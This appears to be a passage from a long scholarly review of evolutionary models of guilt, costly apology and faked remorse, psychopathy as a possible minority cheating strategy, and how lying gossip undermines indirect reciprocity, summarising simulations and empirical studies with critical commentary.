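A strategy that is stable once common may still rarely become common. To find out how often guilt would spread, Rosenstock and O'Connor started 10,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and open defectors. The populations moved towards either all guilt-prone players or all open defectors. With *n* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.95, the guilt-prone outcome was most common when an apology cost 0.4. With *p* = 0.9, it was most common at a cost of 0.2. When fakes worked less often than that, any cost made the guilt-prone outcome less likely.

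These best costs are well above the minimum in the table, probably because the table is for populations in which fakers are rare. A random population starts with many fakers, as well as unconditional cooperators they can exploit.

Costly apologies also make it harder for guilt-prone players to spread. In a population of only guilt-prone players and open defectors, the guilt-prone need to make up about 5% of the population to spread when apologies are free, 21% when an apology costs 0.2, and 33% when it costs 0.4. The threshold rises because the formulas subtract the cost of an apology every time a guilt-prone player defects, even in retaliation against a defector. Few people would apologise to a thief for no longer lending him money, so the model probably exaggerates how much costly apologies hurt guilt-prone players.

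Guilt does best when apologizing demands more of fakers than of sincere people. When Rosenstock and O'Connor increased the demands on fakers alone, guilt always became more likely to prevail. Victims could create this difference without being expert judges of emotion if they tended to ask more of people who seemed insincere.

### Victims who don't keep count

The guilt-prone players in this model are very forgiving. With *p* = 0.95, a faker who defects in almost every round still gets a guilt-prone partner to try to cooperate in about 10 of 20 rounds. An apology is equally likely to succeed no matter how many the victim has already heard.

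If victims forgave each partner only once, a faker would earn about 24 from each partner instead of 40.4, even if apologies were free. Sincere players would lose little, because a given partner slips twice in only about 2% of 20-round partnerships. So the model may overstate the need for costly apologies between people who know each other well. But where people often change partners, a faker can always find someone who hasn't heard them apologize before.

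In the model, the chance that a fake works, *p*, also stays the same however common fakers become. McNally and Jackson found that deceivers could persist as a minority only when deception worked less well as it spread. The model therefore explains how guilt could keep fakers out, but not why sincere and false apologies exist side by side. If victims became more suspicious as fakers spread, a lasting mixture might be possible here too.

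Guilt-proneness also combines two behaviours that could occur separately, apologising and forgiving. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare the combination to a green beard and acknowledge that they don't explain how the two became linked.

### Guilt that punishes its owner

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a guilt threshold. Each defection adds 1 to an agent's guilt. An agent that reaches its threshold punishes itself, which lowers its payoff by γ and gives its partner nothing.

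The partners play a fixed number of rounds, Ω. As before, an agent that helps loses *c* and its partner gains *b*. Some agents never feel guilt and either always cooperate or always defect. Repentant agents defect in the first round, punish themselves, and cooperate from then on. Unreformed agents punish themselves after each defection but keep defecting.

In the first version of the model, agents felt guilty about defecting whatever their partner did, and open defectors always won. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and 10 rounds, an open defector gets nothing from a repentant agent in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. Two repentant agents playing each other get 9 − γ each.

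In the second version, agents felt guilty only if their partner had cooperated or had also shown guilt. A repentant agent that met an open defector felt no guilt and kept defecting, so neither got anything. This left the unreformed agents as the main threat. They earn 18 from a repentant partner, but they punish themselves ten times:

| Cost of guilt (γ) | Two repentant agents earn | An unreformed agent earns from a repentant one |
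|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 each | 13 |
| 1.1 | 7.9 each | 7 |

Pereira and colleagues compare unreformed agents that pay only a small γ to people who pretend to feel guilty. Guilt has to hurt enough to make these agents worse off than repentant ones, but not so much that it uses up what repentant agents gain by cooperating afterwards. In one-to-one contests, repentance has the advantage over both kinds of defector when

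*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*)

With the numbers above, γ must be between 1 and 9. The range is wider when partners stay together longer or cooperation brings larger benefits. It shrinks if agents tolerate more of their own defections before they feel guilty, because they have fewer rounds left to cooperate.

When Pereira and colleagues simulated 100 agents that copied more successful ones, repentance was the most common strategy over a much smaller range, from about 1 to 1.5. With *b* = 4, the range was about 1 to 5. The contests with defectors leave out agents that always cooperate, which never have to punish themselves and so do better than repentant agents when γ is greater than *c*. But once these cooperators spread, open defectors can exploit them and do better still.

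Faking guilt is also harder in the model than in life, because an unreformed agent can't show guilt without losing γ from its payoff. A defector that could show guilt without this penalty would earn 18 from a repentant partner, whatever the value of γ. So making guilt more painful for those who feel it doesn't deter someone who only acts it out. An apology that requires a sacrifice deters fakers only if the victim can check that the sacrifice was made, as with a returned cupcake or a day's unpaid work.

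### Should guilt depend on the other person's guilt?

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), the preprint of their 2025 study, compares social guilt, which agents feel only towards partners who cooperate or show remorse, with non-social guilt, which they feel whenever they defect, whatever the partner does. Social guilt protects an agent from unrepentant cheats, but the agent has to watch its partner, which takes effort. The model deducts this effort from the agent's payoff and lets both kinds of guilt compete.

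When any agent could meet any other, the population tended to cycle. Agents with non-social guilt replaced those with social guilt because they cooperated just as well among themselves without the cost of watching each other. Open defectors then exploited them. Agents with social guilt could replace the defectors if the cost of watching was low enough, below about 0.73 with 10 rounds, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and γ = 1. The limit is this low because agents with social guilt incur the cost in every round with an unrepentant defector, but only once with each other.

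Guilt did much better on a grid of 900 agents, each interacting with four neighbours, than in a fully mixed population. With *b* = 2 and a watching cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt was the most common strategy on the grid for values of γ between about 1 and 8. In the mixed population, it did best only when γ was close to 1. Non-social guilt, which never succeeded in the mixed population, survived in some grid populations when the watching cost was higher.

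Non-social guilt became common in networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had many connections and most had few, provided that *b* was 4. Agents also cooperated more in these networks than on the grid. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute this to clustering, in which agents with a conscience mostly interact with each other, so defectors have fewer chances to exploit them.

Someone whose neighbours are mostly decent can safely feel guilty without checking whether the neighbours deserve it. This fits how guilt seems to work in families and close friendships, where people often blame themselves without asking whether the other person would do the same. But nobody in the model defects by accident or displays guilt without taking the punishment, so it doesn't show that such a community could keep out fakers.

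### Did guilt evolve, or only apology?

None of these models shows that someone who apologises or makes amends must also feel guilty. The philosophers Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey have tried to explain what the feeling adds. They find guilt puzzling because it often seems to harm the people who feel it, leading them to confess, accept punishment and sometimes become depressed. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* (2016), published in Emotion Researcher, asks whether guilt evolved because it benefits individuals, their groups or both. The models of apology show that guilt could benefit individuals.

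Ramsey and Deem later argued that most evolutionary accounts of guilt explain why expecting to feel guilty may keep people from cheating, but not why people go on suffering after they have cheated, or why anyone should treat them better for it. If a group ignored or exploited its guilty members, their guilt would only harm them.

Ramsey and Deem appeal to empathy. As Kurth summarises their view in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, a person who expresses guilt shows others that they are in pain. People who see this tend to feel some distress themselves, become less angry, and want to relieve the suffering, for example by letting the person back into the group. Ramsey and Deem assume that empathy is older than guilt, so expressions of guilt would have had an effect from the beginning.

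On this account, guilt has a use that a calm decision to apologise wouldn't have. But victims who respond to visible suffering are also easier to fool, because a cheat who sobs convincingly will get the same sympathy as someone who is really in pain. Empathy can explain why people forgive, but not how they avoid forgiving people who are faking.

Another theory treats guilt as a way of learning from bad outcomes. If someone refuses to share food with a sister who then falls ill, the pain of guilt makes them reconsider how much weight to give her welfare. The LessWrong essay *Guilt* objects that people also feel guilty when their plans succeed. A man who kills his brother to inherit the throne may feel terrible even though his plan worked. This example counts against the idea that guilt only corrects failed plans, but it doesn't refute the idea that guilt teaches people to give more weight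 to the welfare of those they harm.

Kurth doubts that Ramsey and Deem have explained guilt, because much of what they describe fits shame equally well. The usual contrast between the two emotions, in which guilt makes people repair the damage and shame makes them hide, relies heavily on one questionnaire. Its questions mostly pair guilt with helpful reactions and shame with harmful ones, so the questionnaire itself partly creates the contrast. The evidence that remorse leads to lighter punishment may also be about shame. In those experiments, mock jurors read about defendants who apologised, sobbed or looked down with a trembling voice. These could be signs of shame, which, unlike guilt, has a recognisable posture and expression.

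The more recent paper *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* reports that people feel more guilt and more shame when they have done more harm and when they are more responsible for it. Harm has a stronger effect on guilt, while responsibility has a stronger effect on shame. These results give some support to the idea that the two emotions have separate functions, but they don't show which one evolved, or how.

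Kurth thinks that shame probably evolved biologically and guilt probably didn't. Shame resembles the submissive displays of other primates, which prevent attacks by dominant animals. Human ancestors could have adapted these displays to show that they accepted the group's rules. If empathy had already made shame effective, it is unclear why selection would have produced a second painful emotion with much the same function. Guilt has no distinctive facial expression and no clear precursor in other primates, and some small societies have no word for it. Kurth suggests that guilt developed culturally as societies grew and gossip and public criticism became less effective. Expressions of guilt could then have worked because people already tended to forgive those who made amends.

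The missing word for guilt is weak evidence, since people can have an emotion without naming it. The missing facial expression matters more for faking. If guilt has no distinct expression, victims can check little except words, tears and general signs of distress, all of which a good actor can produce. Whether an apology is believable would then depend more on what the apologiser gives up and on their record. The models of apology would still apply if Kurth is right, because they don't depend on whether people inherit guilt or learn it.

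Kurth also points out that children come to feel and recognise guilt later than shame. Even so, something like guilt appears early. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes an experiment in which toddlers broke an adult's favourite toy. Those who confessed or tried to repair the toy went on to help the adult more often and more quickly with an unrelated task. The review cites similar results for children aged two to five. An apology is worth believing when displays of guilt are linked to later conduct in this way. But these children had little reason or ability to fake guilt, so the results can't show how well the link holds among adults who have both.

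### Guilt when nobody can punish you

Guilt is worth trusting only if it affects what people do when they could get away with cheating. In the largest test of this, 7,978 participants in 20 countries chose between a selfish and a more generous way of dividing real money with a stranger who had no way to respond (Molho, 2025, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*).

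Some participants knew exactly how each choice would affect the stranger. Others could find out for free or choose not to. In a third condition, participants had full information and their choices were public. The researchers expected information to bring out guilt and publicity to bring out shame.

In *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (University of Amsterdam, 2025), 60% of participants chose the generous option when they knew the consequences, compared with 41% when they could avoid knowing. The difference appeared in every country studied. The main reason to think guilt was involved is that people who scored higher for guilt relative to shame on a questionnaire responded more strongly to the information. The experiment varied what people knew rather than how guilty they felt, so other motives may explain part of the gap.

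Dolan (2025) reports in *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* that the effect of publicity fell within a range the researchers had defined as negligible. But participants used pseudonyms in front of an audience of strangers. As Molho acknowledges, people may care much more about the opinion of those who can treat them differently later, so the result doesn't show that shame or reputation is unimportant in ordinary life.

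The study also leaves open whether guilt is biological or cultural. The effect of information didn't depend on how much a country emphasized guilt over shame, which might suggest something common to all people. But all 20 countries are large societies, where Kurth would expect people to have learned guilt.

The results give qualified support to Frank's idea that a conscience restrains people even when cheating is safe. Many participants were generous to a stranger who could neither reward nor punish them. Yet some people who would have been generous with full information avoided learning how their choice would affect the stranger, which made it easier to be selfish. In the "cooperate without looking" model, by contrast, people show that they are trustworthy by not finding out what they could gain from cheating. People who avoid learning about the harm they cause may still have a real conscience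 and feel sincere remorse when confronted with it, but their remorse is not a reliable sign that they will look next time.

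## Does psychopathy persist because most people cooperate?

People with psychopathy seem to be the closest real-life match to the deceivers in the models. They exploit others' trust and feel little remorse, though some can imitate it well. They are also uncommon, as one would expect if deception works best on people who rarely encounter it. Some psychologists have therefore proposed that natural selection preserves psychopathy as a minority strategy in a mostly cooperative species.

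Even if a minority of deceivers can persist in a model, researchers need evidence about people with psychopathy to show that they are such a minority. Useful evidence would include how many there are, how many children they have and whom they harm.

### Traits and diagnoses

Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which covers emotional traits such as callousness (factor 1) and impulsive and antisocial behaviour (factor 2). A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the case history and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40 in North America and 25 in Europe.

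*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reports that about 1–3% of the general population and 20–30% of prisoners have psychopathy, and that it is at least twice as common in men as in women. The cutoff score for psychopathy is a practical convenience. Most researchers now think the traits vary by degree, so someone who scores 29 is much like someone who scores 31.

Studies of students and other volunteers use questionnaires instead, with statements such as "I often admire a really clever scam". High scorers have more psychopathic traits than their peers, but few would meet the clinical threshold. Prisoners who do meet it are unrepresentative in another way, because they got caught, so if psychopathy is a strategy of deception, it failed for many of them.

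### Mealey's two kinds of cheat

The best-known evolutionary account of psychopathy comes from the psychologist Linda Mealey. In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), she started from Frank's theory of the moral emotions and argued that it leaves room for a few cheats who fake the signs of those emotions. Cheats do well while they are rare, but as they spread, people become more watchful and the cheats meet one another more often.

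Mealey, who used the word "sociopath", thought that people become cheats by two routes. Primary sociopaths are at the extreme end of an inherited range of temperament. They react weakly to threats and punishment, so ordinary upbringing doesn't teach them guilt or shame, and they exploit others in any circumstances. Negative frequency dependence keeps their number small, and Mealey expected to find a similar percentage in every culture.

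Secondary sociopaths have a less extreme genetic predisposition. They turn to cheating in response to early circumstances such as poverty, inconsistent discipline or a disrupted family, especially if they would struggle to compete by ordinary means. Their number should therefore rise and fall with social conditions.

Mealey cites a 1987 study by Satterfield as evidence for two routes. Among people from lower-class homes, those at high biological risk were 7 times as likely as a comparison group to have an arrest record. The ratio was 25 for middle-class homes and 28 for upper-class homes, because hardly anyone in those comparison groups had been arrested. This suggests that hardship can lead people into crime without much inherited risk, while people from comfortable homes seldom turn to crime unless their biology disposes them to it. But the study doesn't show that natural selection shaped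 either route to crime.

One way to test the theory is to compare its predictions with those of two rivals. In the first, psychopathy is caused by harmful mutations that arise faster than selection can remove them. In the second, children develop psychopathic traits as a useful adjustment to a harsh environment.

| | Strategy that does well while rare | Harmful mutations | Adjustment to hardship |
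|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Low, with success falling as it spreads | Low | Depends on conditions |
| **Children** | As many as other people have, over the long run | Fewer | More than others raised in the same hardship |
| **Heritability** | Substantial | Substantial | Partly inherited sensitivity to surroundings |
| **Relatives** | Spared from harm | No special reason to spare them | Spared from harm |

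### Rare, but perhaps too rare

A prevalence of 1–3% fits Mealey's theory and the mutation account equally well. Mealey's theory could also fit many other figures. In McNally and Jackson's example, deceivers make up 2% of the population if deceiving has a cost of 0.48, almost as much as the 0.5 cost of helping, and a lower cost gives a larger share. Nobody knows the real cost, so a low frequency is a weak test of the theory.

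A better test would be whether psychopathic people do worse where they are more common, or whether every culture has a similar percentage of them. Ene and colleagues report that researchers haven't established whether rates differ between cultures. When they wrote, nobody had measured psychopathy in a small-scale society, although such societies are the best available guide to how people lived for most of human evolution.

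Psychopathy could also be too rare for the theory. Hunt and Jaeggi (2022), in *Specialised minds*, argue that selection is very unlikely to have shaped a specialised minority if most ancestral groups didn't contain a single member of it. They take their group sizes from recent hunter-gatherers, whose bands average 28 people and whose periodic gatherings average about 165. If cases occur at random, the chance that a group includes at least one is as follows:

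| Share of the population | Band of 28 | Gathering of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 25% | 81% |
| 3% | 57% | 99% |

Psychopathy, at 1–3%, is common enough that most large gatherings would have included a case, but many bands would have had none. Because relatives share genes, real cases would probably cluster in fewer bands than the table suggests. Hunt and Jaeggi use this reasoning to conclude that severe, chronic forms of autism and schizophrenia are too rare to be specialisations. A condition common enough to be a specialisation may still have some other cause.

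Deceivers also have a harder time in small bands. One person in a band of 28 is already 3.6% of the group, and everyone soon learns what he is like. Hunter-gatherers ostracise people who don't cooperate, so Ene and colleagues expect psychopathic traits to reduce reproductive success in such societies. A deceiver might escape his reputation by moving between bands, but each new band would have to accept him.

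The evidence on heritability is stronger but no more decisive. In twin studies, genetic differences between people account for about 40–60% of the variation in psychopathic traits. Mealey's theory that selection maintains psychopathy as an inherited strategy requires some heritability, but harmful mutations would also make the traits heritable.

Ene and colleagues object that frequency-dependent models usually describe distinct types. In bluegill sunfish, for example, some males grow large and care for young, while small "sneakers" mate quickly and leave. Psychopathic traits instead vary by degree and depend on many genes and experiences. This objection doesn't rule out such models, since Hunt and Jaeggi note that negative frequency dependence can also maintain a continuous range of types, and Mealey herself placed primary sociopaths at one end of a continuum. But it is harder to say who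 is following the strategy when the range is more gradual.

### Do psychopathic people have more children?

If a minority strategy is at its stable frequency, its members should leave as many descendants as everyone else, on average over many generations. If they left more, the strategy would still be spreading. Supporters of the theory nevertheless often look for signs that psychopathic people reproduce more than others.

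Ene and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on psychopathy and reproductive success. In a 2018 community sample, men and women with higher psychopathy scores had fewer children for their age. In a 2019 sample of people past reproductive age, those with more emotional coldness, deceitfulness and recklessness had greater reproductive success. In another 2019 study of people past that age, manipulative and grandiose people had more children but fewer grandchildren. If that result holds up, counting children but not grandchildren would overstate their success.

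A 2012 international study, as Ene and colleagues describe it, compared women's psychopathy scores with fertility figures for their regions. Regions with higher scores had higher fertility but also more deaths among mothers and infants, and poverty could explain both patterns. Jurjako cites the study in *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* as evidence that psychopathic traits increase women's reproductive success, but the comparison doesn't show that the women with these traits were the ones having more children.

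Most other studies measure sexual behaviour rather than number of children. People with psychopathic traits tend to have sex earlier and with more partners, but where contraception is available, this does not necessarily lead to more children. They also tend to invest less in their children, though this may do less harm if the other parent or the wider family makes up for it. People with strong factor 2 traits also have worse health.

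The different parts of psychopathy may affect reproduction in opposite ways. In a 2017 study of male convicts, those with stronger interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, had more children, while those with more callous or impulsive traits generally had fewer. If charm increases fertility and recklessness reduces it, selection may never have favoured the whole combination of traits that clinicians call psychopathy.

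### Do they spare their relatives?

Relatives share many of a person's genes, so exploiting them undoes some of that person's own reproductive success. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012) used this in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* to test whether psychopathy is an adaptation or a disorder. People with psychiatric illnesses are more likely than others to be violent towards relatives. If psychopathy is a disorder too, they reasoned, offenders who are more psychopathic should harm their relatives more often. If it is an adaptation, these offenders should spare relatives at least as much as other offenders do.

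Krupp and colleagues studied the files of 289 violent men at a Canadian mental health centre, of whom 109 scored at least 25 on the checklist. They looked only at the offence that led to each man's admission. The victims were parents, children or full siblings in 32 cases, other blood relatives in 9 and non-relatives in 248.

Men with higher psychopathy scores tended to be less closely related to their victims. This association was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001), but the scores explained only a small part of the variation in relatedness. The association remained when Krupp and colleagues excluded 53 sexual assaults, in which an aversion to incest might have protected relatives. When they instead excluded 49 men who had been living with relatives, its statistical significance was borderline (*p* = 0.065).

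The main problem is that the study compares the share of victims who are relatives, not rates of violence. Suppose a psychopathic man attacks one relative and nine other people over his lifetime, while another offender attacks one relative and three others. Relatives are 10% of the psychopathic man's victims and 25% of the other man's, although both men's relatives are in the same danger. Krupp and colleagues considered whether the wider variety of crimes that psychopathic men commit could explain their result. They argued that a less selective offender should harm more relatives, since relatives are rarely victims of violence. This doesn't rule out the possibility that psychopathic men simply commit more violence against non-relatives.

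The comparison group is also a problem, because some of the less psychopathic men may have had psychotic illnesses that made them more dangerous to their families. Krupp and colleagues reply that if psychopathy were a disorder, all the psychopathic men would be disordered too, so the comparison should favour the disorder hypothesis. But this assumes that every disorder makes people more violent towards relatives. The result is therefore evidence against psychopathy being a disorder that has this effect, but weaker evidence against it being another kind of disorder.

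The files contain little evidence that psychopathic men move around to escape their reputations. Their psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to the distance between their birthplaces and their crimes (a correlation of 0.08). Men who spare their relatives from violence may still mistreat them in other ways. In one study of memoirs by people who described their parents as psychopathic, the children recalled manipulation, emotional abuse and sometimes physical abuse.

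### Psychopathic traits in cooperation games

The theory suggests that psychopathic players should exploit cooperative partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Mokros and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 psychopathic male patients and 24 men from the general population. Each played against a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row. The psychopathic men defected more often and earned more. But this opponent was easy to exploit, because a player could defect every other round without triggering retaliation.

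*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* also found that psychopathic traits reduced cooperation. As a group, though, the inmates cooperated in 55% of their prisoner's dilemma choices, and about two thirds of their choices in response to another player's trust were reciprocal. *Take the Money and Run* summarises research on students, which found that pairs who scored high on psychopathy ended up in mutual defection more often than pairs who scored low.

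Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) reported a different result in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*. They gathered questionnaire scores from 448 male students and recruited 31 from the highest quarter and 29 from the lowest. Each played 40 rounds with one partner. Two cooperators earned 2.5 points each, and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator got nothing.

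High scorers didn't defect significantly more than low scorers. In the opening round or after a partner had cooperated, they defected 42% of the time, compared with 45% for low scorers. The main difference was in how they responded to a defection: they retaliated 78% of the time, compared with 68% for low scorers. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may even support cooperation by making others afraid to cheat them.

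The two groups won almost the same total, 73.5 points for high scorers and 74 for low scorers. High scorers had an advantage of about half a point per round only after a statistical adjustment for the players' own choices and several other factors. The stakes were also tiny, at one cent per point. The high scorers averaged 66 on a scale from 26 to 104, close to the middle, so the experiment provides little evidence about clinical psychopathy.

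After the same adjustment, high scorers paired with each other earned about a point less per round. This might look like negative frequency dependence, but everyone earns less when partners cooperate less. What matters is whether high scorers lose their lead over low scorers as high scorers become more common. Balbuena and colleagues turned the students' behaviour into computer strategies, whose average earnings over 40 rounds help to answer this:

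| | Against a low scorer | Against a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Low scorer earns** | 80 | 74 |
| **High scorer earns** | 81 | 75 |

The high scorer is 1 point ahead against either partner, so the lead stays the same however common high scorers become. In a population of only these two strategies, high scorers would slowly take over, and everyone would end up with 75 points instead of 80. This constant lead doesn't fit Mealey's theory, which requires the lead to disappear at some point.

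Balbuena and colleagues also ran simulations with a third strategy, starting with 5% high scorers. Tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs when it was the third strategy. When the third strategy was a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes defected without provocation and sometimes failed to retaliate, the high-scoring strategy took over in all 50 runs, so psychopathic behaviour never settled as a minority in either set of simulations.

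These simulations can't show whether rarity helps psychopathic players, because the strategies seem to have met one another equally often, regardless of how common each was. If players in the starting population had met at random, tit-for-tat would have earned 78.9 points, below the average of 79.8, and so would have declined at first. A simulation that tests the effect of rarity has to account for how often the types meet.

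In an experiment reported in *Cooperation and psychopathy* (Testori, 2019), people cooperated less in groups with more people who scored high on psychopathy, whatever their own scores were. Earlier research on cooperation had concentrated on outside influences such as networks and punishment, according to the introduction to the published study, *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*. The experiment shows that psychopathic people can reduce cooperation around them, which would leave less for them to exploit, but it doesn't show whether they would then do worse than everyone else.

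People with psychopathic traits also treat some people better than others. Balbuena and colleagues cite research in which people with these traits cooperated or defected depending on how valuable they expected a partner to be in future. In *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) asked 60 people to divide money with members of their own university or with outsiders. Those with strong impulsive and irresponsible traits favoured their own group more. A person who exploits strangers but cooperates with useful partners would be harder to identify than the defectors in most models, who always defect, and might not need to fake friendship with those partners.

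### A simulated population of selfish risk-takers

*Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* (Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle, 2022) presents a revised version of the simulation from Testori's thesis. The simulation includes two traits associated with psychopathy, selfishness and risk-taking, but no deception. Each population starts with 250 agents, a tenth of them selfish risk-takers and the rest generous and cautious.

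In each generation, the agents gather resources and then share them. Selfish agents gather 80% of the resources available to them and put a fifth of what they gather into a common pot. Generous agents gather 50% and put in all of it. The pot grows by half, the community pays for any damage that selfish agents do, and everyone gets an equal share of what is left. If one unit is available to each agent, a selfish agent keeps 0.64 before the pot is shared and a generous agent keeps nothing. The selfish agent therefore stays 0.64 ahead whatever the mix of the population, provided that it survives gathering.

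The risk of death had the largest effect. With no risk, the selfish agents multiplied so fast that the population outgrew its resources and died out after about 70 generations. With a 25% risk, the population survived and about 85% of it was selfish. Testori and colleagues then let generous agents match the average contribution of the previous generation. Selfish agents were still the majority at a 25% risk, but generous agents made up half the population or slightly more at 0% and 50%.

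The psychopathic type in this model is often the majority, unlike Mealey's rare cheat. The two types also coexist for a different reason. In the first version, about 15% of a selfish agent's offspring turned out generous, which is roughly the generous share of the whole population. Generous agents seem to survive largely because selfish parents keep producing them, not because generosity does better when it is rare.

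The thesis concluded that selfish risk-takers become helpful, and perhaps essential, in times of hardship. Testori and colleagues support this only in part. They expected scarcity to favour the selfish type, but in the first version of their model the selfish share differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points between rich and poor environments. Scarcity mattered more when they added a personal penalty for selfishness, but mainly by making whole populations die out. Communities with more selfish agents grew larger when generous agents gave unconditionally, but this benefit was unclear when generous agents adjusted their giving to what others gave.

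### Other ways the traits could persist

Harmful mutations can remain in a population without benefiting anyone. Suppose a mutation arises in 1 of every 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and a single copy reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 1%. Selection removes the mutation as fast as it arises once about 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene have it. One such mutation would affect few people. But if 2,000 genes influenced psychopathic traits, people would carry four of these mutations on average, since everyone has two copies of each gene, and a few would carry ten or more. This would explain why the traits are heritable, vary by degree and are rarely extreme.

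The evidence on fertility is too inconsistent to rule this account out. However, Krupp and colleagues raise the difficulty that psychopathy is not associated with the signs of disturbed brain development found in psychosis or intellectual disability. Mutations that disrupt the brain broadly would probably produce such signs, but mutations with narrower effects might not.

Psychopathy could also be a by-product of traits that are useful in moderation. Some fearlessness or charm may help a person lead others or find a partner, while high levels of all these traits together do harm. Krupp and colleagues similarly suggest that there is an optimal dose of the relevant genes, with disadvantages for people who inherit too many or too few. In one sample of 203 company professionals, eight people (3.9%) scored above the clinical threshold, compared with about 1% of the general population. With so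 few cases, this is weak evidence that psychopathic traits bring success, although it is sometimes interpreted that way.

The account based on flexible development is closest to Mealey's idea of secondary sociopathy. Del Giudice and colleagues proposed in 2011 that frequent stress in childhood can reset the body's stress response. In some children, especially boys, the response becomes weak. These children feel less fear and care less about disapproval, which protects them from constant distress and makes it easier to take risks. In a dangerous place where many people die young, these traits might be an advantage.

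Genes and upbringing both seem to matter. In a study of 561 adoptive families, children whose biological mothers reported more antisocial behaviour showed more callous traits at 27 months, even though these mothers had no contact with them. Praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother reduced the effect. This fits flexible development, but also the simpler idea that a harsh upbringing damages children and a kind one protects them.

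To tell an adaptation from damage, researchers need to compare people who grew up in the same hardship and see whether those with psychopathic traits did better. The 2017 study of convicts comes close to this, and found that callous men had more children only if they had grown up in families with substance abuse. But it used a single sample of prisoners, and the number of children a man has doesn't show how well they survive. Ene and colleagues add that psychologists who use adaptive explanations often rely on intuition about which traits suit a harsh environment, whereas biologists would build a mathematical model.

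### Strategy or disorder?

Whether psychopathy is a mental disorder depends partly on how "disorder" is defined. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield defines it as a harmful dysfunction. The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture and occur because some internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do. A heart that can't pump blood is dysfunctional in this sense, but a heart that beats unusually quietly isn't, because selection didn't favour hearts for their sound.

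The philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that psychopathy is a disorder on any plausible definition. Psychopathic people often end up in prison and without lasting relationships, and their brains process emotion and attention in unusual ways. Jurjako grants for the sake of argument that the condition is harmful but denies that anyone has shown a dysfunction. If selection favoured people who felt little fear or guilt, the unusual brain activity would be part of how psychopathy works as a strategy. Wakefield accepted that even extreme antisocial personality would not be a disorder if it were an adaptation, though he thought it unlikely to be one.

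Jurjako also describes experiments in which some of the abnormalities disappeared when psychopathic people had to pay attention to a threat or an emotional face. They startled normally, recognised the emotion and showed normal activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Psychopathic people may therefore have intact emotional capacities but differ in what they pay attention to. A fault in attention could also be a dysfunction, however, so these experiments don't settle the dispute.

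On Wakefield's definition, if psychopathy is an adaptation, it isn't a disorder. But showing that it isn't a disorder would not prove that it is an adaptation, because psychopathic traits could also be ordinary variation that selection has neither favoured nor removed.

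## What protects cooperation in groups that contain deceivers?

Most of the models so far match two players and leave the victim to protect himself. People in groups can also ask around before trusting a stranger and punish cheats together. But deceivers can spread false reports, hide from punishers, or pretend to be punishers.

### False reports and the collapse of reputation

Ann helps Ben, who never repays her. Carl hears that she helped Ben, and helps her when she needs it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because the return for a favour comes from someone other than the person who received it. It allows strangers to cooperate if people know who deserves help.

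How accurately people must judge each other depends on how large the benefit of helping is relative to its cost. Indirect reciprocity works only if 1 − 2μ > *c*/*b*, where μ is the chance that one person misjudges another, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is its benefit. If the benefit is three times the cost, fewer than a third of judgements can be wrong. If it is one and a half times the cost, fewer than a sixth can be wrong.

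Nobody can watch everyone, so people rely on gossip. In a 2009 model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, players ask one another about third parties and adopt whatever answer they get. Occasional mistakes do little harm because nearly everyone shares the correct opinion after enough rounds of gossip. However, the model leaves out lying, since its players always report what they believe.

In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) used the same model but allowed players to lie. Each player followed one of four reporting rules: tell the truth, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or say the opposite of what they believed. At the start, at least 80% of the 100 players told the truth, and at least 80% followed a cooperative rule of helping players with a good reputation and refusing or punishing the rest.

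The players also share a norm for judging one another. Under all four norms in the study, helping a good person earns a good reputation and failing to help one earns a bad reputation. The norms differ in how they treat someone who deals with a bad person:

| Norm | Helping a bad person earns | Refusing or punishing a bad person earns | Runs in which cooperation survived, out of 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
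| Simple-standing | A good reputation | A good reputation | 96 |
| Shunning | A bad reputation | A bad reputation | 89 |
| Scoring | A good reputation | A bad reputation | 2 |
| Stern-judging | A bad reputation | A good reputation | 0 |

The runs covered benefits from 1 to 5 times the cost of helping. Számadó and colleagues counted cooperation as surviving if its level was still above 5% after 10,000 steps. Even with this low threshold, it survived in fewer than 6% of runs under the best norm. Starting with 90% cooperators and truth-tellers raised the highest number of runs in which cooperation survived only from 96 to 107.

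In this model, players gain nothing from their reports, true or false, and never meet the listener again. Selection therefore doesn't act on honesty, and the share of liars drifts at random until reputations are too unreliable to guide anyone. When the runs ended, the four reporting rules were present in random proportions, and the most common behaviour was to help nobody.

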